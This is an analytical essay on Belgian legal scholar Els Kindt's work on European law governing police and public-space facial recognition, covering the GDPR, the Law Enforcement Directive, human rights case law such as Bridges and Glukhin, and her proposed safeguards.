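# Els Kindt on police and public-space use of facial recognition in Europe

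## Els Kindt and the European law on facial recognition

Els Kindt is a Belgian legal scholar who works on biometric data, which includes fingerprints, faces, voices and other traits that a computer can use to tell people apart. Facial recognition raises the hardest questions in this field because a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person noticing. Kindt examines which European rules apply when a police force, a city or a football club uses facial recognition in a place open to the public, and what would make that use lawful. Kindt's answer has changed little since a 2013 book. The use must comply with data protection law and also pass a separate test under fundamental rights law. The first step in that test is to check whether any law allows the use.

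Kindt took a doctorate in law at KU Leuven, on the data protection aspects of biometric technologies. According to Leiden University's page *Els Kindt*, she is a senior researcher at KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law, a lawyer at the Brussels Bar and, since September 2016, a visiting associate professor at Leiden. The page is undated, but publications from 2025 still list both universities: Leiden in Kindt (2025), *EU biometric data regulation*, and Leuven in a chapter by Sumer and Kindt with several colleagues. She also set up the Biometric Law Lab at Leuven (IViR, *C.A. Jasserand*). In September 2018 she joined the board of the European Association for Biometrics, which brings together industry, researchers and public bodies (Biometric Update, *Privacy expert Dr. Els Kindt joins EAB board*, 2018). She has probably left the board, since she is not on the list of members that the association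 published around spring 2025, though it still listed her on a separate volunteer committee in September 2023. She has co-written two studies on research data for the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators meet, and in January 2025 she completed a study for the European Commission on the prohibitions in the AI Act.

Biometrics came to Europe's public spaces through policing and border control. In 2004 the EU obliged its member states to store facial images and fingerprints in passports, and around the same time it built large databases on asylum seekers and visa applicants. Employers, schools and event organisers later began using biometrics too. The EU's data protection law at the time, a 1995 directive, had no provisions specific to biometrics. *The privacy legal framework for biometrics* (2009), a report Kindt co-edited for the FIDIS research network, expressed doubt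 that the existing framework could deal with these uses.

### From a face to a match

Catherine Jasserand, a colleague from the Biometric Law Lab, breaks facial recognition into steps in *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement* (2025). A camera captures an image. Software finds the faces in it, improves the picture and extracts each face's features. It then turns these into a template, a mathematical representation of what is distinctive about the face, and compares it with one or more stored templates. Templates in the system of the American company Clearview AI consist of 512 data points, according to a complaint by the privacy group NOYB.

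The number of stored faces that a system compares with a new one makes a great legal difference. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a passport gate checks that a traveller's face matches the picture in the passport. Identification is one-to-many, meaning that the software searches a set of stored faces to find out who someone is. Verification can work without a central database, since the reference template can be stored on a phone or card that the person controls. For that reason Kindt, in *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union*, a 2020 chapter, follows the Council of Europe and several regulators in treating verification as less risky.

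Police use identification in two ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of stored faces of wanted or missing people. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators search a database for faces that match those in recorded images, such as footage of a robbery. The French criminal records system, which police can search in this way, held about six million images of suspects and victims in 2019. Jasserand points out that "real-time" has no technical definition, so the line between live and retrospective use is less clear than the names suggest.

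Neither kind of search gives a certain result. Light, angle, age and camera quality vary, so two pictures of one person rarely give identical templates. The software can only compute how similar two templates are, so somebody has to choose the score above which it reports a match. A lower threshold misses fewer people but produces more false alerts.

A larger watchlist also produces more false alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, so it seldom makes this mistake. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, the system makes 1,000 comparisons for every passer-by, and the chance of a false alert rises to about 1 in 100. If 20,000 people cross the square that day, the police can expect about 200 false alerts. Even if ten people on the watchlist also walk by and the system identifies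 them all, about 95% of the alerts will be wrong.

Kindt also cites 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which false positive rates often differed between groups of people by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates were especially high for African people and women.

### Which law governs whom

Two EU laws from 2016 cover different uses of facial recognition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most public and private bodies and applies directly in every member state. Directive 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and criminal justice authorities when they process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. Member states must write the directive into their own law, so the rules for police differ somewhat between countries.

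The applicable law depends on who uses facial recognition and for what purpose. A football club that scans faces at the turnstiles comes under the GDPR, even if it does so to keep out violent supporters. A police force looking for a suspect in the same crowd comes under the Directive, whose Article 10 permits biometric identification only where "strictly necessary". The same force comes under the GDPR when it uses face scans to let its own staff into the building. Since 2024 the AI Act has added rules for the AI systems themselves.

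Two catalogues of rights stand above these laws. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects private life. The Convention comes from the Council of Europe, a larger organisation separate from the EU, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has final authority to interpret it. Besides privacy, Kindt lists free expression, free movement, non-discrimination and assembly as rights at stake, and a camera at a demonstration could affect all of them at once.

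### The Convention test

Once a measure interferes with private life, the state has to justify it. Kindt sets out the test in three parts.

1. **Legality.** An accessible and sufficiently certain law must allow the interference.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve one of the aims that the Convention recognises, such as public safety or the prevention of crime.
3. **Necessity in a democratic society.** The measure must answer a "pressing social need", the reasons for it must be relevant and sufficient, and the interference must be in proportion to the aim.

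A police force that wants to run live facial recognition in a railway station will have little trouble with the second part, since catching criminals is plainly a legitimate aim. The third part is harder. The force has to show a pressing need, not just that the tool would be useful, so it must point to a real problem at that station or with those suspects. Its reasons must also support this particular measure. A general rise in crime would hardly justify a watchlist of people with unpaid fines. Finally, the force has to justify scanning every traveller when the police have no interest in nearly all of them.

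But the force must first meet the requirement of legality, and here Kindt relies on *Kruslin v. France*, a Strasbourg judgment of 1990. French police had tapped a telephone on the orders of an investigating judge and recorded Kruslin, a guest of the subscriber. France relied on general powers in its code of criminal procedure, which the court found too vague because they did not specify whose telephones a judge could have tapped, for which offences or for how long. The court wanted clear and detailed rules, especially because "the technology available for use is continually becoming more sophisticated".

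The same reasoning applies to cameras. A broadly worded power covers more as the equipment improves, even if the law stays the same. A parliament that once allowed the police to film a street has not thereby considered whether they may also identify everyone in it, and a citizen who reads the old law could not foresee that they would.

Belgium was an early example. A bill to amend its 2007 camera law at first mentioned "smart cameras" expressly, but parliament dropped the words, reasoning that the definition of a surveillance camera already covered such devices. Kindt (2013), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Proportionality Principle for Biometric Applications*, disagreed because the definition does not mention biometric techniques. By then, some Belgian police zones had told parliament of projects with intelligent cameras, including face recognition. On a strict reading of *Kruslin*,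 Kindt seems to have the stronger argument, since the bill's first draft shows that the legislature could easily have been explicit.

### Two reviews instead of one

That chapter is from *Privacy and Data Protection Issues of Biometric Applications*, the 2013 book in which Kindt compares Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Its central proposal is that every biometric system should pass two proportionality tests, one under data protection law and one under fundamental rights law.

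The two tests sound alike but differ in what they cover. Under data protection law, the processing must be lawful, and the data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose that the operator has specified. This test largely takes that purpose as given. For example, a nightclub might scan every guest to keep out people who have started fights. If it states this purpose clearly, stores templates instead of photographs and deletes them on time, it may do rather well on the first test. The second test covers whether the club may scan guests at all. It requires that a law allow the scanning, that there have been enough fights to show a pressing need, and that scanning everyone be proportionate to the aim of stopping a few.

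Kindt has since repeated the argument. She describes her 2022 chapter, "Biometric data processing: Is the legislator keeping up or just keeping up appearances?", as a case for a "double framework" of GDPR and fundamental rights. In the newsletter of the IEEE Biometrics Council (2023), whose readers are mostly engineers, she used a machine-learning term, calling fundamental rights the "ground truth" for biometric applications, even those that comply fully with data protection rules.

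Kindt treats the human rights review as separate from the data protection review, although data protection law also exists to protect fundamental rights. Some authors read the human rights review into the data protection rule that a purpose must be legitimate. Kindt replies that this weakens the review, because it keeps only the weighing of interests and drops the demand for a proper law. In 2013 there was another reason to separate the two, because the 1995 directive did not cover police files and the Convention did. That reason has lost most of its force now that the police have their own directive. Both 2016 laws also bring the reviews closer together by requiring an impact assessment for high-risk processing, in which the user examines risks, necessity and proportionality beforehand. The reviews still differ on legality, since an impact assessment cannot supply a missing law. Kindt maintains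 that the GDPR and the Directive alone do not settle whether anyone may deploy live facial recognition.

Kindt holds that Convention rights also apply directly between private parties, so a shop or a stadium would face the second review as well. This position is more contestable because the Convention binds states. The Strasbourg court has dealt with abuses by private parties mainly by holding the state responsible for failing to prevent them, and one could argue that this is enough. The disagreement does not affect how the law applies to police use.

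The book also uses the double review to explain why regulators had been hard to predict. National data protection authorities decided on biometric systems case by case, and all invoked proportionality. But they disagreed on whether they were applying the data protection test, the human rights test or both, and they were unclear about the three parts of the human rights test. An authority that stops once the purpose looks sensible will approve a system that a stricter one rejects because it meets no pressing need. Companies and citizens could not know in advance which test would decide a case.

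The decisions she collected support this fairly well. In a 2001 opinion on a biometric pass for discos and sports venues, the Dutch authority accepted that operators generally have a justified interest in collecting visitors' data to keep order. The Belgian authority refused a seemingly similar system. In 2000 the French authority, the CNIL, approved one central fingerprint database and rejected another of the same type. In 2007 it announced that central storage of fingerprints required a strong security imperative, but its examples included both a nuclear installation and a room at the office of an intellectual property adviser. Kindt thought that this diluted the criterion, which understates the problem. She also found the terms themselves confused in a Belgian opinion of 2008, where by her reading the Dutch text has "justified" where it should have "lawful", and "legitimate" where it should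 have "justified".

It is harder to say how much of this comes from mixing up the two reviews. The facts differed from case to case, as did national laws. In the French system that won approval, for instance, the operator had split and encrypted the database. Nearly all the examples also concern access to workplaces, schools and clubs, so they apply to police cameras only by analogy. A regulator that kept the two reviews separate would still have to decide how much disorder makes a need "pressing", and two sensible regulators could disagree.

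Kindt partly concedes this in the remedy she proposes. She considers proportionality flexible enough to deal with new technology, but concludes that the authorities' decisions gave too little legal certainty and that legislation had to set out the safeguards for biometric data. When the book appeared, the EU was already negotiating the laws that might have set out those safeguards.

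## 2016 to 2020: the Law Enforcement Directive and stored face images

The two laws of 2016 gave the EU its first general definition of biometric data, with the same wording for private organisations, such as football clubs, and for the police. Kindt objects that it leaves out the photographs and camera footage that facial recognition uses. Companies and public bodies can collect such pictures under the ordinary rules for personal data, and the stricter rules apply only once somebody runs facial recognition software on them.

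### What counts as biometric data

Data must meet four conditions to count as biometric:

1. They are personal data.
2. They result from "specific technical processing".
3. They relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
4. They "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

The second condition excludes the most data. Neither law explains the phrase, but Kindt expects lawyers to read it as biometric processing, the step in which software turns a picture into a template. On that reading, a passport photograph in a government database, CCTV footage of a square and a holiday picture on a social network are not biometric data. Recital 51 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes that precede the binding text, supports this reading by stating that handling photographs should not "systematically" count as handling sensitive data. Confusingly, the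 definition gives "facial images" as an example of biometric data, although an unprocessed image fails the second condition.

The condition about technical processing was a late addition. The European Commission's proposal of January 2012 covered any data about a person's characteristics that allow unique identification. In 2014 the European Parliament kept this broad wording and added biometric data to the GDPR's "special categories", sensitive data that may not be processed without a specific exception. The Council of the European Union (2014), where ministers of the member states sit, then inserted the condition, which appears in its draft of 19 December. The footnotes to that definition record that France asked what "behavioural characteristics" meant and that Switzerland found the term "biometric data" too broad, but they include no reason for the new condition. In the final negotiations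 of 2016 the legislators also narrowed the ban on processing, so that it covers biometric data only when they are processed to identify a person uniquely.

Kindt traced the origin of the Council's change in a 2018 article, "Having yes, using no?". The title sums up the resulting law fairly well, since an organisation may have the pictures but may not freely use them to identify people.

Other definitions are broader. The international technical standard for biometric vocabulary counts images as biometric data at any stage of processing, and Biometric Update reported in 2023 that Kindt saw some regulators contradicting this standard. The EU has not been consistent either. *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's 2018 rules for police use of the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, repeat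 the phrase "specific technical processing" but list photographs as biometric data.

That chapter, which Kindt co-wrote, also mentions an argument that the Law Enforcement Directive already covers unprocessed photographs because it has no counterpart to the GDPR's Recital 51. *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, an earlier paper by the same group (Sumer, Menendez and colleagues), made the argument more firmly. It seems weak, since the binding definition is the same in both laws and a missing explanatory recital can hardly change what it means. Writing alone in 2020, Kindt read both laws as excluding raw images.

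### Article 10 of the Directive

The GDPR starts from a ban on using biometric data to identify people and then lists ten exceptions. The Directive contains no such ban. Its Article 10 lets the police process biometric data for identification if this is "strictly necessary", if there are appropriate safeguards for the person's rights, and if one of three grounds applies:

- EU or national law authorises the processing.
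- It protects the vital interests of the person or of someone else.
- The person has "manifestly made public" the data.

A search for a kidnapped child could fall under the second ground. Kindt says the third is meant to cover social media. She notes in a footnote that the last two grounds do not seem to need an authorising law. That would be hard to reconcile with the Convention's requirement of legality. A detective could rely on the third ground to run a suspect's public profile picture through a face search, even if parliament had never considered such searches.

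The gap is probably smaller than the footnote suggests, because Article 8 of the Directive requires a basis in EU or national law for all police processing. Recital 33 adds that this law should be clear, precise and foreseeable. Some law must therefore exist in every case, but it could be a general police act that never mentions faces, much like the Belgian camera law Kindt criticised in 2013. The Commission has said that a national law which merely repeats Article 8 is not enough. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues note in *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* that it has not said how detailed the law must be. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, commissioned that evaluation and published it in May 2026.

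### Protection that begins at use

Kindt's main criticism, in the 2020 chapter for the AI Now Institute, has three steps.

The first concerns the definition of biometric data. Under it, an image becomes biometric data because of what somebody does with it, regardless of how easily the image could identify a person.

Large collections of faces can therefore grow under ordinary rules. A company may store pictures of people with their consent, or because it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs theirs. Sumer and colleagues cite a staff list with photographs as an example. The police may also collect facial images without meeting the Directive's special conditions for biometric data. Kindt compares such collections to the database of Clearview AI, which gathered its pictures from the internet.

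Finally, the police can search these collections later, and the people in them may never hear of it. The GDPR lets member states restrict the right to information for reasons such as public security, and the Directive has a similar provision.

The search itself does come under Article 10, because the software has to process the stored faces to compare them. But Kindt objects that residents had to hand over their portraits before anyone proposed the search. A government that proposed to photograph ten million residents for a police database would have to defend the plan in public. If it already holds ten million portraits from identity cards, it only has to defend a new use of existing files, which is much easier.

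Kindt also argues that the definition is out of line with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The court held that keeping the data interfered with private life, whatever the police later did with it. *Gaughran v. United Kingdom* (2020) extended this to a photograph. Police in Northern Ireland had indefinitely kept the DNA profile, fingerprints and custody photograph of a man convicted of drink-driving. The court took facial recognition and facial mapping into account, found that keeping all three interfered with his private life, and ruled against the United Kingdom, as it had in *S. and Marper*.

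*Gaughran* supports Kindt well, because the judges considered what the police could do with the picture without requiring that a search had taken place. But a state can still justify storage that interferes with a Convention right. Both judgments also concern people whom the police had arrested and could name, so they apply less directly to strangers on CCTV. And a state can satisfy the Strasbourg court without calling a photograph "biometric" if its ordinary storage rules are strict enough. It may therefore be too strong to say that the definition conflicts with the case law, though it does withhold extra protection at a stage where the court already considers a right to be at stake.

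### Kindt's definition and a camera archive

Kindt proposes a different definition, which goes back to her 2013 book. It has three elements:

1. The data relate, directly or indirectly, to "unique or distinctive biological or behavioural characteristics" of human beings.
2. They are "used or fit for use by automated means".
3. The use in question is to identify living people, to verify their identity or to verify a claim about them.

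Suppose a city keeps footage from its street cameras for 30 days, and on day 20 the police search it with facial recognition software for a man who robbed a shop. Under the 2016 definition, the archive holds ordinary personal data until day 20, when the software produces biometric data by extracting templates from the faces. Under Kindt's definition, any footage sharp enough for the software is "fit for use" and is therefore biometric data from the moment of recording. Footage from a camera mounted so high that every face is blurred would probably fall outside her definition.

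The new wording would achieve little by itself, however, because Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 10 of the Directive apply their special rules only to biometric data processed for unique identification. A city that keeps footage to deter vandalism has no such purpose, so its archive would count as biometric data but fall outside both articles until the police used it to identify someone. Kindt therefore also wants the law to restrict the storage of such data in databases before it turns to a ban on identification. The city would then have to justify the archive from the day it was created.

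The definition's breadth is a harder problem. Whether footage is fit for automated use depends on the software, so a blurred recording could become biometric data when a better program came out. A newspaper's photo archive would also qualify. Legislators would have to write exceptions for such cases, and Kindt already objects to the broad exceptions in the present law.

*New Surveillance Technologies in Public Spaces* (Lequesne Roth, 2021) examined facial recognition in thirteen European countries. It was written for the Urban Agenda for the EU, a programme in which cities, member states and EU institutions work together. Lequesne Roth's first recommendation was to amend the legal definition, and she suggested Kindt's proposed wording in full, with credit. The study gives its author's views and does not commit the Commission. The AI Act later adopted its own definition, which still requires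 technical processing.

### One rule for identification and verification

Kindt also complains that the law treats identification and verification alike, although verification carries less risk. The GDPR is unclear on this point, because its definition of biometric data covers data that "allow or confirm" identification, which includes both functions, while the ban in Article 9 mentions only "uniquely identifying" a person. In the 2018 article, Kindt read the ban as excluding verification. Jasserand had argued two years earlier that biometric data used for either function were sensitive. The European Data Protection Board agreed with Jasserand in its 2023 guidelines on police facial recognition, and the Spanish authority has since taken the same view under the GDPR, according to Sumer and colleagues.

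This outcome strengthens Kindt's complaint. A bank that stores a customer's template only on the customer's own phone now faces the same default prohibition as a shop that scans everyone at the door. The bank may qualify for an exception more easily, but the law does not explicitly favour the safer design. Kindt wants legislators to discourage or ban the risky functions and encourage protective ones, such as templates that a company can revoke and that nobody can link across databases.

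The missing distinction between one-to-one comparison and searching a crowd matters less for the police. Comparing one traveller with one passport affects one person and needs no watchlist, so strict necessity is far easier to show than for a crowd search. But police must still draw the distinction case by case, an approach that had led to uneven decisions by the regulators in Kindt's 2013 book.

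### What protects stored images today

The simplest of at least three replies to Kindt's criticism is that ordinary data protection law already covers raw images. The city in the example needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and it must delete the footage when it is no longer needed for that purpose. It must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts, because the GDPR requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas. Kindt accepts that these duties exist but reports that organisations find such assessments very difficult in practice.

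The ordinary rules can stop police from collecting images at all. In 2020 the French group La Quadrature du Net forced the Paris police to stop filming protests with drones. As Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues recount, the group argued that recording images was already processing of personal data under the Directive and that no law allowed it. It did not have to show that anyone had used facial recognition. But the outcome depended on the absence of a law allowing the filming. Where a law allows the cameras, the ordinary rules require only that the footage be necessary, not strictly necessary.

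A second reply concerns pictures that people post online. In 2021 Lequesne Roth asked for restrictive guidance on data "made public", and the Board's 2023 guidelines largely provided it. In the Board's view, someone who publishes a photograph has not made public the biometric data that software can extract from it. They would have to publish the template itself, which hardly anyone does. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but if courts accept this reading, the third ground of Article 10 is almost useless for facial recognition, and much of Kindt's worry about it disappears.

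The Board's reasoning depends on the distinction between image and template that Kindt criticises. Under Kindt's definition, a selfie would itself be biometric data, so a person who posted one would arguably have made biometric data public. Anyone who adopts that definition should therefore also tighten or delete the third ground.

The strongest evidence that the law has moved since 2020 comes from the Court of Justice of the EU. Bulgarian law required the police to take facial images, fingerprints and DNA from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. In January 2023, in case C-205/21, the court ruled that Article 10 forbids such systematic collection because an accusation alone does not make it strictly necessary. The authorities must consider each case individually, including the seriousness and circumstances of the offence and any links to other investigations.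 A later ruling, C-80/23, added that national law must oblige the police to check and demonstrate strict necessity themselves rather than leave that assessment to a court.

The Bulgarian rulings apply the strict standard to collection, before anyone runs a search. For the records police make of suspects, protection therefore starts earlier than Kindt's 2020 chapter suggests. The criticism still applies to pictures taken for another purpose, such as identity-card portraits and street footage.

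### The Directive in practice

The EDRi evaluation covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia, mostly using research from 2023 and 2024. EDRi campaigns against police surveillance, so its examples may over-represent failures, but many of its findings concern published laws and judgments that others can check. All five countries copied the Article 10 wording, including the strict necessity requirement, into national law. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues conclude that the authorities generally fall short of the standard set by the Court of Justice.

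The clearest case is Bulgaria, where by May 2026 the government had not proposed any amendment in response to the two rulings and the police were still systematically collecting biometric data. German law had no concept of strict necessity before the Directive and has not yet taken account of C-205/21. In Greece, the police obtained handheld devices for checking faces and fingerprints in the street. The Greek regulator found that the police had originally made no impact assessment, had no clear legal basis and had not shown strict necessity. Slovenia looks better, as its regulator examines the legal basis of police processing and has consistently found that the authorities met the conditions for sensitive data, though in some other cases it found no sufficient basis.

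The French case bears most directly on Kindt's argument. France meets the requirement of an explicit law, because its code of criminal procedure expressly allows the police to run facial recognition on the millions of pictures in the criminal records system. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, accepted these searches as strictly necessary because officers could not compare so many images by hand. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues object that this confuses necessity with usefulness. They seem right, since the court's reasoning makes searches easier to justify the more faces a state has stored.

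The French system also supports the point about notice, since the French regulator, the CNIL, found in October 2024 that many people did not know the system held data about them. The CNIL found serious violations of the rights to information, access, correction and erasure, and gave the authorities until 31 October 2026 to comply. Hamburg and Slovenia require the police to give people further information after collecting data without their knowledge, while French law does not specify when the police must do so.

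These national differences now matter across borders. A 2024 reform of the Prüm system, through which European police forces exchange DNA, fingerprint and vehicle data, added facial images from national police databases. A photograph that one country keeps under weak rules can therefore turn up in another country's search.

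## 2019 to 2022: police trials, Clearview AI and Kindt's proposed safeguards

Police forces were already testing live facial recognition on the public while lawyers debated what counts as biometric data. The best-documented trials took place in Britain, where police started using the cameras before anyone had settled which law allowed them. Kindt mentions these trials only briefly.

### London and South Wales

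London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019, at places such as the Notting Hill Carnival and a shopping centre in Stratford. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics, reviewed the last six in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They drew on observation in the control rooms, police briefings and the force's legal documents.

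In those six deployments the software produced 46 matches, of which 42 could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 of those 42 as not credible. They tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases but lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the wrong person 14 times and the right one eight times, so 19% of the 42 matches were verifiably correct. The true share could be somewhat higher, since nobody checked the identities of the people who got away or whom officers had dismissed.

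The officers' record is more worrying than the software's, because at least 14 of the 26 matches they approved were wrong. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". At one deployment in Romford, officers in the street saw the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled control room decisions to leave someone alone, but never a decision to stop someone.

Staff assembled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. Police stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones that would probably not have put them on the list. Avoiding the cameras could mean an 18-minute detour, and officers sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious.

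No law expressly authorised any of this. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, because they lacked a clear legal basis and the police had not properly examined whether they were necessary. Kindt's 2020 chapter cites the review in a footnote, as reading on the rights that police use of the technology affects, but does not discuss its findings.

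The legal question soon reached court in a case against another force, South Wales Police, which deployed live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The cameras scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street and at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost immediately. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won on three of five grounds on appeal.

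The main ground was legality. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. One police document allowed officers to list "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. Officers did not need reason to think that a listed person would be at the chosen place.

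The judges accepted that published local policies can count as "law" if they limit discretion enough, so they did not insist on an act of parliament. Kindt goes further and wants legislators to set the conditions. *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024) makes a similar case for legislation, noting that later national police guidance is not binding and that South Wales Police may now put witnesses and possible victims on watchlists.

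The court also found the force's impact assessment deficient. Kindt (2021), in *Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms for Facial Recognition*, picks out this finding in one sentence, as an example of "a lack of proper assessment". The court's reasoning was narrower than that suggests. It rejected several criticisms of the document, which had explained the system and discussed the right to private life. The assessment failed because it assumed that the deployments complied with that right, when rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the system could be used were missing. A more careful assessment would have helped only if it had led the police to write those rules. The case therefore supports Kindt's point about assessments less well than her older argument that a separate human rights review must ask whether a proper law exists.

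Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and said that many negligible effects do not add up by "simple multiplication". But he had challenged two particular deployments, and the court accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require weighing the effect on everyone. The judgment is therefore weak authority for the proportionality of a permanent programme. The combined effect matters for the right to assembly, because a demonstration may not take place if thousands of people stay away to avoid the cameras.

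### Brussels Airport and Brøndby Stadium

The Belgian federal police had bought four cameras with facial recognition software for Brussels Airport in early 2017. The software took snapshots of passing faces and compared them with police watchlists. Skin colour, glasses and beards caused so many false matches that the police switched off the comparison in March 2017, but the system kept taking snapshots. The Supervisory Body for Police Information, which oversees police data in Belgium, learned of the project from a magazine interview with the head of the federal police in July 2019.

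The police replied that a legal basis already existed and that new legislation was "unnecessary", as The Brussels Times reported. They relied on a 2018 amendment that lets them use "smart cameras". The oversight body disagreed and halted the project. The amendment did not say when or how police could use facial recognition, and it provided for a technical database only for number plates. Even snapshots stored for a fraction of a second formed a biometric database that the law did not allow.

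This closely resembles Kindt's 2013 objection to the Belgian camera law, that a broad definition of a camera does not authorise facial recognition. Kindt does not draw the parallel herself, as neither the 2020 chapter nor the 2021 brief mentions the airport.

In May 2019 the Danish data protection authority permitted the football club Brøndby IF to use facial recognition at its stadium entrances to identify people the club had banned. Danish law requires private organisations to obtain such a permit if they process sensitive data for reasons of "substantial public interest", one of the GDPR's exceptions.

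Kindt cites the permit in a footnote to illustrate that the exception is too vague to show whether anyone may use live facial recognition at large stadium events. The permit settled the matter for one club, but the Danish statute only empowers the authority to grant permits for sensitive data in general, so a regulator rather than parliament decided whether a football crowd could be scanned. On Kindt's view, a more specific law should have come first.

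### Bans and the essence of a right

In 2020 Kindt proposed that policymakers consider bans or moratoria on particular uses of biometric technology, such as live facial recognition. She would allow exceptions where the use is strictly necessary and proportionate for substantial public interests described by law. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor went further and called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces.

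Kindt was stricter about live facial recognition that affects the essence of a fundamental right, such as the right to peaceful assembly, writing that this "should not be left to case-by-case assessment". Under the EU Charter, a measure that destroys the essence of a right is unlawful no matter how useful it is.

*Bridges* shows why someone might distrust judging each deployment separately. That approach weighs finding a few wanted people against a scan that lasts a moment, so the police will usually win. A rule made in advance can take account of how routine use of the cameras affects protest.

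It is hard to say when the use of a camera interferes with the essence of the right. If police at a march search only for one man who has threatened to bring a knife, the march can probably go ahead much as before, but if they identify every marcher, many people may never march again. Kindt gives no criterion for the cases in between. A legislature could ban facial recognition at demonstrations altogether, but police could then not use it to find the man who made the threat.

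In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro some days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so the European Court inferred it from the circumstances, including how quickly officers had found him.

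The judges found violations of the rights to private life and free expression. They called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use, and strongly doubted that Russian law provided them. But they decided the case on necessity, finding that the use of facial recognition was unjustified because Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody. The outcome supports Kindt's concern about protest, but the method does not, because the court weighed the facts of one case and left open what police may do about serious crime.

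### The 2021 brief

Kindt wrote the 2021 brief for the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation that works on transatlantic relations. It covers what existing regulatory tools can do about facial recognition, mainly impact assessments, technical standards and certification.

Kindt traces the idea of impact assessments to environmental law, which requires potential polluters to study the effects of their projects. The assessments relieve regulators of work they often lack the staff to do. If the planned safeguards may not be enough, the user must consult the regulator. But police and companies assess their own projects with little official guidance, and critics call the result a box-ticking exercise. Kindt wants technical, legal and social experts to work with users and citizens to catalogue the uses of facial recognition and the common risks of each.

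Technical standards apply mainly to developers. Besides the standard for biometric vocabulary, Kindt points to ISO/IEC 24745, which covers the protection of stored biometric data, including revocable templates. Standards could also require accuracy and limit bias. However, they are mostly voluntary, industry largely drives them, and a system that meets all of them can still be used for an unlawful purpose.

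On the risk of bias, Kindt again relies on the 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered algorithms from almost 100 developers. On photographs from around the world, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, though algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. On American police photographs, false positives were most common for American Indians. They were also more common for children and elderly people.

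NIST still runs these tests and now publishes false positive rates by sex, age and region of birth for each algorithm. The best algorithms have become much more accurate since 2019, but differences between groups persist. Error rates also depend on the match threshold that the police choose. *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* cites independent tests of the systems used in London and South Wales. At lower thresholds, the software produced more false positives, and significantly more for Black people than for white or Asian people.

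This limits what certification, the third tool, can achieve. An independent body could certify to police forces that a product meets good standards. But Kindt notes that Europe had little experience with data protection certification and no scheme for facial recognition. She adds that certificates would cover mainly technical matters. A certified algorithm can still discriminate if the police set the threshold too low, and certifying the software would not have corrected London's outdated watchlists.

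The system therefore needs supervision while it is in use, and Kindt asks for strong, independent oversight bodies whose staff understand biometrics as well as law and ethics. South Wales Police would have benefited from such a body. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its software was biased, although there was no clear evidence that it was. The High Court had been reassured that an officer reviews each match, an "important failsafe", but the London figures suggest that this check is weaker than the court assumed.

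Kindt's most demanding proposal, made in the conclusion, is that an independent body should review and authorise police use of biometric technology as an investigative tool beforehand, in cases defined by law. This would address the defects in *Bridges* quite directly, because the police would have to explain to an outsider whom they were looking for and why they were looking there. The British Information Commissioner had also asked for independent authorisation when the case was before the High Court.

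The brief is better read as a supplement to Kindt's 2020 position than as a retreat from it, although it never mentions a ban or a moratorium. Kindt still says that public authorities must justify facial recognition within limits set by legislation, and she offers the three tools for use "in the meantime". The brief is about existing tools, so the omission of new bans is weak evidence that she changed her mind.

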